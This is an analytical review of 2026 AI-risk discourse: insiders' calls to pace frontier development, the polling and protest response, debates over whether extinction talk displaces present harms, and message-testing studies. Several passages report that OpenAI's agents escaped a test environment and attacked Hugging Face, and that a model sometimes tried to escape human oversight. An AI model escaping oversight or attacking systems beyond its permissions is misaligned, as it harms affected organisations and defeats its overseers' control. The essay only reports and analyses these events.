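Anthropic's own vocabulary changed during the year. Quartz (2026) reported in June, before the break-ins, that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The employees' statement in July did not include the word "pause", and by November Amodei had rejected the idea outright. But the November essay proposed speed limits in law, while the June proposal was for an option that governments and companies might never use, so the change was not simply a retreat.

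A company head can also say things that protesters can't say convincingly. When Amodei warns that his industry is moving too fast, he knows the systems from the inside and appears to be arguing against his own commercial interest. Campaigners such as Irreplaceable use this credibility by quoting insiders. Its "In their own words" section supports a freeze that most of the companies' leaders oppose, and includes a quotation that puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent.

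But a chief executive who raises the alarm is likely to be the first person reporters ask for a solution. Amodei described competition between companies as the danger, and his plan left the companies in business with more time for safety research. In his essay, he portrayed executives as people in a difficult position who need help to behave well, whereas protest framings typically portray them as wrongdoers.

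Outside evaluators move the discussion further towards the technical framing, because their work requires access, expertise and agreed tests, and the public has no obvious part in it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. That would catch a company breaking its promises, but not one whose promises were too weak. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside some banks, but bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers. METR, the research organisation he named as a possible evaluator, can publish criticism but can't order a company to stop.

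In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written in early December, Mowshowitz said that Anthropic and OpenAI had not fully delivered even the access they had promised evaluators. The companies let evaluators in, he said, but did not treat them like employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He still considered the commitment excellent.

Verification is more than a substitute for a pause, because the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wanted also depends on it. The tools the employees requested could make a pause possible later, and perhaps the evaluators could too. Whether they do depends on who is allowed to use the findings and for what purpose.

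### When did the public notice?

No consistent count of news articles is available for these months. The GDELT dataset of articles about AI governance ends in June 2026, so it can't show whether journalists wrote more about risk after the break-ins or which framing they used. The comparisons below instead use searches in one country, polls, sign-ups and crowd sizes as proxies for attention.

The search data come from Hungary. Portfolio's *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Google Trends analysis from 18 September, found that searches for "Hugging Face" rose in August and September. Searches for Amodei and Altman picked up only in September, after almost no interest before. Searches for the main chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, showed no clear jump, and were so common that searches for the two executives were barely visible on the same graph. The rise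 in searches for Hugging Face may not all be about safety, because people also look it up to use its site or follow its business.

American polling also points to September. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who reported soon after Coxon's resignation that the importance voters attach to AI had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. The growth over that year may have been small, however, and AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

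Journalists noticed the same timing. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes how other parents questioned a congressman about AI at his daughter's hockey match and how a Miami minister got questions at Bible study. Soares told the Journal that his message "never broke containment until now". In the Czech Republic, Respekt's *Kdo přežije ve věku AI* (2026) observed that AI insiders had given similar warnings for years, but that the warnings attracted unusual attention from the public and politicians around the world only in September.

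The break-ins changed behaviour sooner in some places. A vice-president at the security company Quest Software told the Journal that his customers had once assumed nobody would target them, but were now preparing to be hacked. This was a technical response by people whose job is computer security. For everyone else, the attack may have been hard to picture, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. A story about a named person who quits a job and explains why on television is much easier to follow.

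Some later reports misreported what had happened, and their readers could easily have missed that one company's agents had attacked the other. Amodei called the attack the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described as a joint project between the two companies. The Indian Express called it an experiment.

It is hard to attribute the attention in September to Coxon's warning because too much happened at once. OpenAI had introduced its GPT-6 Astra model at the start of the month and acknowledged that the model sometimes tried to escape human oversight. Coxon's warning followed within days, and Amodei's essay came four days after that. An event study with matched windows would have at most four days on each side to separate the effects of the warning and the essay. Coxon's warning might also have sounded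 much less plausible without the July attack.

### Polls, petitions and crowds

In the second half of September, two polls asked Americans about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC interviewed thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers.

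CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people worried about AI harming humans but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and they wanted companies and government to share responsibility for managing it. On this evidence, most Americans would accept something closer to "pace" than to "freeze". A majority that wants AI to slow down and also wants to beat China has not yet faced the choice between the two. In Downs's cycle, that choice would come in the third stage, when people realise what a solution would require them to give up.

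Neither report includes earlier results for the same question, so these polls can't show that the break-ins changed anyone's mind. Many people may already have thought in June that AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC poll does show that neither party was an obvious choice for people worried about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job.

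Petition totals are even harder to compare, because the rules on who could sign differed. The employees' statement, open only to employees of a few companies, had 1,324 signatures in its first weeks. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures for the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which almost anyone could sign. The employees' statement made the news because of who signed it.

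Sign-ups to PauseAI UK's campaign surged in September, but street protests in San Francisco did not grow. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters outside a technology conference on 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay. The protest was on a Thursday morning, which probably reduced turnout. On Saturday 14 November, AFP counted about 150 people outside OpenAI, fewer than the lowest estimate for the 11 July march, which took place before the public knew about the break-ins. The November protest was one of about 20 planned around the world, so some people may have gone to one nearer home.

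Elbadil reported about 30 people in New York on 19 November and three times as many in San Francisco. Head Topics' *KI-Blase im Fokus* says that New York marches had grown from dozens to hundreds, but it also puts OpenAI's headquarters in Manhattan, so its other claims need checking. The proxies suggest that many more people were worried and that some were willing to join a mailing list, but they don't show a comparable rise in people willing to protest outside an office.

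### Why did insiders start talking about pace?

One possible explanation is that protesters had already made the case for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that the founders and chief scientists of AI companies were taking up a cause previously championed by sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres. The order of events is consistent with this explanation. Stop the AI Race marched on 11 July for a pause that would bind every company, and 17 days later employees of those companies described the same problem, that nobody wanted to slow down first.

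The similarity is weak evidence of influence, though, because anyone who thinks briefly about a race will notice that problem. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic's June proposal was loosely modeled on nuclear arms control. In September, Amodei did not credit the marches with changing his mind, and he mentioned the 2023 pause letter only to say that a pause "made little sense" at the time, when AI models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them.

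Other kinds of advocacy may have had more effect. Mowshowitz writes that Representative Greg Casar took extinction seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was therefore ready to react when the news came. But one politician's response to a book is weak evidence about the effect of marches or about people inside the companies. A better test would be to count how many of the 70 public comments that signatories left on the employees' statement on its first day mention protesters, the break-ins or the signatories' own research.

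Another possibility is that insiders would have responded without any of this, and the best evidence for it is the dates. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems able to design their own successors could arrive before most institutions were ready. That month Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved far too slowly for the technology, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control. The employees' statement followed the June argument closely. When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it cited its June research, not the break-ins.

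Still, the break-ins seem to have changed what insiders were willing to do. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and in September Amodei wanted to use that option, giving the attack as one of his two reasons. One OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events had shown that more safety work was needed than his colleagues had thought. The summer's training pauses are also hard to explain without the break-ins. Most likely, the argument for slowing down already existed inside the companies, and the break-ins made it urgent.

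Critics suspect that the companies adopted the language to keep control of the remedy, a charge related to the older claim that talk of extinction serves the industry. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement. The word "pace" let the companies support public concern without accepting a pause. The accord, the first remedy they adopted, fits this suspicion particularly well because it lets them police themselves. Amodei was also preparing to sell shares in Anthropic. Alberto lists "marketing ploy" among the readings of Amodei's first essay, though he chose to take Amodei at his word.

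In his November proposals, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further, and opposed any law that would weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. An executive who only wanted to keep regulators away would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. The 267 employees who signed anonymously also don't seem to have been speaking for their companies. They would have had little reason to hide their names from employers who agreed with them, though some may simply have wanted to avoid publicity.

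Amodei could sincerely want binding rules and still prefer rules that let Anthropic keep training large models. The choice of words can't settle what he wants. Anthropic's conduct would reveal more, especially if Congress considered a bill that let outside evaluators stop a training run against the company's wishes.

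## Does talk of extinction or a pause crowd out other AI risks?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. An arts and humanities specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence was easy to talk about but not necessarily the greatest risk. The complaint became much more common in 2023. After the pause letter that March, as Bristow and colleagues recount, other researchers objected that it focused too much on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

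The argument has four steps:

1. The public, newsrooms and legislatures have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of the attention they give to AI.
3. That attention would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms, and laws against them, therefore get less attention than they would have had.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. People who make the argument often leave out the third step, though the conclusion depends on it. An article about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software, but it might also replace one about a new phone, or lead an editor to commission more articles about AI. The answer could also differ between public concern, news coverage and policy effort, since a person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings.

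Calls for a pause raise an extra difficulty because halting the training of larger models would leave today's hiring software and deepfake tools in use. The studies below cover extinction talk in general and don't measure talk of a pause separately.

### The case that extinction talk displaces other harms

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI executives make documented problems look small by saying their products could one day wipe out civilisation. Kayser-Bril says this claim also suggests that only the people who build the systems can control them. He contrasts this strategy with that of American tobacco executives, who decided in December 1953 to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, an approach other industries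 copied.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

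This shows that extinction was added to the list of risks, but not that it displaced discrimination or deepfakes. Kayser-Bril also infers the companies' intentions from what they gained. He doubts that executives secretly agreed on a strategy, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked. The pause letter fits his argument poorly because the Future of Life Institute organised it, not the companies.

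Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, explain in more detail how displacement might work. They compare alarm about AI to a moral panic, in which public outrage far exceeds the actual harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, journalists and politicians exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is inverted, because the people who sell the product are raising the alarm, and saying that it could destroy civilisation also advertises its power.

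Luccioni and LaCroix put much of the blame on the word "AI", which covers chatbots, hiring software, data centres and machines that don't exist yet. People switch between these meanings and come to picture a single agent with a will of its own. Attention then shifts from disputes about who owns the data, who bears the environmental harm and who gets the profits to the engineering problem of controlling that agent. Luccioni and LaCroix think that protesters who march against "AI" unintentionally support this picture and the companies' hype.

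Luccioni and LaCroix use the break-in at Hugging Face as their example. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like unpredictable behaviour by a machine, when it raised ordinary questions of cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility. This kind of displacement wouldn't show up in a count of topics, because an event can get wide coverage while the question of who is liable for it disappears. But Luccioni and LaCroix present no new data, and the Associated Press reported that industry critics did blame poor security at the companies.

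### Do AI companies benefit?

Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction helps AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. It makes their technology seem powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It gives executives a prominent place in debates about regulation, where they can call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. Burdensome requirements can also keep out smaller competitors. Media companies benefit too, because dramatic warnings attract readers.

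In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk (who works at the Future of Life Institute) and colleagues (2025) doubt that extinction talk causes much of this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction for the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI funding after 2022. They also note that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. Frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened voters usually want more regulation.

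Kayser-Bril and Swoboda et al. draw opposite lessons from the contrast with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril thinks the contrast suggests that AI companies found a new trick, while Swoboda et al. think it suggests that companies don't need one. Both could be partly right, because a warning that impresses investors now may lead to regulation later.

Even if talk of extinction clearly benefited companies, that wouldn't prove it crowds out other AI risks. A company could gain from such talk while coverage of deepfakes kept growing. Extinction could also be a real danger even if warning about it is good for business.

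### How much of the news is about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, provide the best test of whether extinction takes up a large share of AI news. They used GDELT to find English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and kept those from national outlets that had a political bias rating. They could not download about three-quarters of these because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

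OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that mentioned effects of AI and summarised every negative effect it found, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could belong to several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
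| Societal | Lost jobs, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, but its rank among the 12 that the researchers started with is unknown. They kept only the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that human coders had found. Across all 12, GPT-4o was mediocre, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.60 out of 1.

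The categories also vary widely in breadth, so it's fairer to compare existential risk with single topics. Economic risks appeared in about 25 per cent of the articles, privacy in 13.6 per cent and discrimination in 13.0 per cent. Existential risk was well behind all three. If GPT-4o missed 30 per cent of the articles about existential risk and didn't wrongly include any others, the true share would still be only about 10 per cent.

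These figures also give a rough idea of how much coverage of other AI harms could have been displaced. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk. If each had replaced one article about another AI harm, those other harms would otherwise have had about 8 per cent more articles. That loss would matter to someone campaigning on those harms, but extinction would still be far from dominating the news.

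The average covers nearly three years, though, so it could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction crowded out much more coverage of other risks. It also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story. Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), so some readers saw more of it than others.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using 12,385 articles from the same database and period. The two samples probably share many articles, so the second study is not independent confirmation of the first. The second study sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o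 did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 on a sample of 300 summaries.

This study has no separate category for extinction. Loss of control comes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with complaints that ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to break. The whole category appeared in 21.4 per cent of Israeli articles and 20.0 per cent of American ones, and less often in the other four countries. The share of articles mentioning socioeconomic and environmental harms ranged from 25.1 per cent in Israel to 44.6 per cent in South Africa, and the share mentioning malicious use from 31.1 per cent in the United States to 38.6 per cent in Australia.

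A category can get a large share of coverage without much of it being about the harms critics have in mind. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity more often than left-leaning ones (36.1 against 24.9 per cent), but some of the right-leaning outlets' stories were about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing the country's founders as people of colour. Someone campaigning against mortgage software that discriminates against Black applicants probably wouldn't count those stories as attention to her cause.

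### Do extinction headlines change what readers worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individual readers in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

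Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on existential threats, one on immediate harms and one on AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

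Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in Study 2 they asked about the two separately. In Study 3 they used all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

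| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
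| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people take existential risk a little more seriously. Their ratings of immediate harms also mostly rose, though only one change was statistically significant. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

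The only sign of distraction is a 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in Study 3. Study 3's p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect on readers unlikely, such as a drop of 0.4 points, but can't rule out a small one of around 0.1.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reads more into the result than that, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

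Her caution is sensible, because a participant can give every risk a ten, while editors and committees have limited time and must choose which subjects to cover. The experiments also left out the choice that critics worry about most, in which an editor replaces a story about biased software with one about extinction and readers never see the first story. The relevant comparison for that case is between people who read about extinction and people who read about immediate harms, but the control group read nothing.

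In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, Americans gave protecting workers about as high a priority as human control of AI, which is consistent with the experiments. But the poll is weak evidence because there are no earlier figures to compare it with.

### Has policy effort moved away from present harms?

The evidence on policy is the weakest of the three. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

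Swoboda and colleagues reply with examples of laws and policies. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but some crowding out is still possible, because even a vetoed bill takes up hearings and staff time.

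Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a comparison by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In late 2023, Grunewald looked at what had happened to other AI concerns since extinction became a big topic that spring. Google searches for algorithmic bias had risen. Well-known critics of present harms were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations were still funding those critics' organisations. Copyright was a possible exception, since a simple statistical model linked interest in extinction to slightly fewer searches about copyright.

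Grunewald considered each of these indicators weak on its own. ChatGPT also confounds all of them, because it had increased interest in almost every AI topic. Searches for algorithmic bias could have risen and still been lower than they would have been without the extinction warnings. The grants are weak evidence about later years, because foundations often take months to decide.

The Bletchley summit was better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international processes and national policies were better suited to addressing current harms. That division of work is reasonable only if somebody does address those harms.

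More recent events suggest that other AI risks often do get attention. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention a 2026 British law against AI models that generate child sexual abuse material, and an EU requirement since August 2026 that AI companies mark AI-generated content. They also describe opposition to data centres, which strain local power and water supplies, as one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections that November. San Francisco had temporarily halted data centre construction in October, only weeks after extinction warnings reached a much wider public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction pushes material complaints off the agenda.

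Efforts to address present harms can also lose political support for reasons unrelated to extinction. Biden's executive order covered present harms and also required reports on the most powerful models. President Trump rescinded it because his government wanted less regulation.

Still, some trade-offs are real. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but look useless to someone worried about losing control of AI. A regulator with few technical staff might have to choose between that and testing whether a model can escape its restrictions. Other measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, could serve both purposes.

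The most direct test would be to count the hours one legislature's committees spent on discrimination, fraud and jobs before and after a surge in extinction warnings. The count would need to include hearings unrelated to AI, since the new hearings may have replaced those. If the hours on present harms fell while total hours on AI rose, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

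## Which messages and protest tactics change what people will do?

Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were after reading headlines about AI, but someone can worry about AI, or agree that it is dangerous, without being willing to act. Many people who say they would act never do. A voter can also support a particular law without worrying much about AI.

Agreement is the easiest of these to get. In a King's College London survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of the public said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slowed development. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important.

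Participation is much rarer than stated support. Far fewer people joined PauseAI UK's march in November 2026 than had signed up in September. Researchers therefore have to measure the two separately. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did so in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, asking which policies people wanted and recording whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found widespread pessimism about jobs, although AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue.

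### What does a score of 14 out of 100 mean?

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested which arguments about AI make people willing to act. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who tell pollsters they are concerned and the few who join anything. The Lab planned to give groups different arguments, then measure what people said they would do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

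The proposal was for eight versions and about 1,600 participants. The March 2026 trial was larger, testing 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered subjects including the environment, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The Lab preregistered the trial, recording its plans before collecting the data. Participants read about the harms before the Lab measured their willingness to act.

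The Lab's own summary, in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, ranks environmental harm first, job losses much lower and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, gives scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

Neither account explains the scoring, but the Lab probably set the strongest argument, the environment, at 100 and scored the others relative to it, much as Google Trends does with searches. A raw score of 100 would mean that every reader was completely willing to act, which never happens in surveys. The last figure therefore almost certainly doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act against extinction.

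Suppose participants rated their willingness from 1 to 7. If the environmental argument raised the average by 0.50 points and the extinction argument by 0.07, extinction would score 14. It would also score 14 if the increases were 0.050 and 0.007, a difference too small for any campaigner to notice. On this reading, the score shows that extinction did badly compared with the other arguments, but not how much that matters in practice.

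The trial did measure some behaviour. According to the forum post, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That figure covers all participants, and neither account gives the number who signed after each argument or how many would have signed without reading anything. If the Lab divided participants equally, about 315 people read each argument, and the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

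Truthout reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This doesn't show that anger led people to act, because the Lab could randomly assign which argument people read but not how angry they got. Somebody who already distrusted technology companies might be quicker both to get angry and to sign, so a campaign that made people angrier would not necessarily collect more signatures.

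The Lab has close ties to climate activism. Its founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Preregistration limits how much such sympathies could affect the result, but it would still be useful for researchers with no background in climate campaigning to repeat the trial.

According to the forum post, the same pattern appears outside the trial. About 300 people came to PauseAI's London march in February 2026, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the Pennsylvania petitioners had a specific local decision to influence. As Truthout points out, every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, all of which officials can refuse. Campaigners against extinction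 risk have no equivalent local decision to influence. Environmental campaigns may succeed partly because they have an obvious next step, which a better-written leaflet about extinction couldn't supply.

### "From Catastrophic to Concrete"

An earlier American test also ranked extinction last, but it ranked jobs first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The others work at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The four write as campaigners who want the public to demand stronger rules. But they say in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so their conclusion goes against their own experience.

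Their first piece of evidence is a graph of worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low even then. The Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

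Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a story about one child raised public interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction did. Their graph of searches is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the tall peak for "AI suicide" flattens the other two lines, and a person worried about extinction might well have searched for "AI risk" or the name of a scientist instead. They also date the rise to mid-August in one place and late August in another. A mid-August rise would have begun before Raine's parents filed their lawsuit on 26 August.

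The psychological argument has three parts:

1. People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, they defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging more tightly to what they already believe.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating rate feels unrealistic.
3. People engage more easily with information that they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

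Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Hoes and Gilardi's participants took existential risk slightly more seriously after reading about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the shift was largest among people who had known least about the subject. People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, and the survey had no comparison group, but these listeners didn't dismiss the message.

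The paper also discusses a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that raised public concern about a threat to civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it implies that warnings about catastrophic AI could also start to work once people have a real event to connect them with.

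Their main test took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. It used 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A simple way to score such answers is:

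score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

With these numbers, each message would appear about 3,500 times. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times would score +0.20. Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call everything important. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores always balance around zero, with some of the 18 messages above it and some below, however persuasive they are as a group. A score above zero therefore doesn't show that a message would persuade anyone to sign anything. People only said which message they thought would move them, and nobody had to sign or contact anyone.

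Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can also lower the theme's average. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so poorly that without it the theme's average would have been about zero instead of clearly negative. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

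Their abstract slightly overstates their results. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the results section it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The jobs message scored highest, but focus group participants rarely connected their work with politics, though they cared deeply about it, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about children might therefore lead to more action even though it scored lower.

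The American test and the British trial don't show whether jobs or the environment is the better subject for messages, because the American test included no environmental messages. The two studies also differed in country, date and task. Messages about extinction did badly in both, which is more informative because the studies used different methods.

Claims that the public is losing interest in the danger are less well supported. According to the forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, write that this concern was steady at around 60 per cent. Different survey questions could explain the gap, but the lower figure is not good evidence that extinction warnings have backfired.

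### A real example in the focus groups

The July 2026 break-ins gave campaigners the kind of concrete event that earlier warnings had lacked. Engagious, a research firm, held focus groups on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reactions.

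In the first round of dial tests, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the second round, the firm replaced the executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Listeners then found the warnings that followed much more plausible, and many were horrified. Several brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

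Most participants hadn't heard of the attack before, which fits the other signs that the wider public noticed little until September. It also suggests that a shock can be useful to campaigners even if it gets little attention at first, since they can tell people about it later.

The published findings include neither the number of participants nor the dial scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. A proper experiment would have tested the two scripts on randomly divided groups in the same week.

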